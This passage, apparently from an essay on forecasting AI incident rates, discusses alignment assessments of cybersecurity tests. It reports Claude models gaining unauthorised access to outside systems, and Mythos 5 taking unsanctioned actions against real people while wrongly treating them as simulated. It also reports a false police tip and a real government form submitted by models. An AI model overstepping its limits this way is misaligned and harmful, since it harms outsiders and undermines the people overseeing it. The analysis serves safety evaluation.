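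The estimated rate of an incident depends heavily on which transcripts are counted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious, which gives a rate of about 1 in 120 million. But all four happened in cybersecurity tests that were connected to the internet by mistake. Anthropic had found three of them in an earlier search of 141,000 transcripts, all from cybersecurity tests in which it thought Claude might have had internet access. The rate in that group was 1 in 47,000.

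The rate was far higher in an AISI test that deliberately allowed internet access and ran without the usual cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs, or 21 percent. The incidents differ in severity and involve different models, so the three figures aren't estimates of the same rate. Still, a forecaster who started from the largest set of transcripts would have greatly underestimated the rate in AISI's test.

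Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was targeting were part of a simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, repeated the test in simulated form and found that the model gave invalid reasons for believing this. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They recommend counting bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions that the situation is simulated. A forecaster who discounted such cases would have ignored one of the better warnings.

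Measures of persistence would probably not have flagged the false police tip. Claude's instructions prohibited logging in and sharing personal information but not submitting forms, and Anthropic thinks Claude was making up example content, not trying to deceive anyone. The warning signs in the setup were that the model had access to live websites, could take actions that are hard to undo and could submit a form without a person's approval. Expert ratings of independence, supervision and reversibility could have identified the test as risky without predicting what Claude would write.

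Such indicators are easy to choose in hindsight. To find out whether they predict anything, Anthropic would have to count how often tests with the same features caused no trouble, which it could do from its transcripts. It could record which tests had live access and which blocked the model's progress, then compare the rates of unintended actions.

Future tests will provide less evidence of this kind, because Anthropic has cut off live internet access in all its internal evaluations. This protects outsiders, but the practice websites used instead bring back the problem of realism. They can also fail in simpler ways. In one of the October cases, an unreleased research model submitted a real government form after the practice copy failed to load or the model accidentally closed it.
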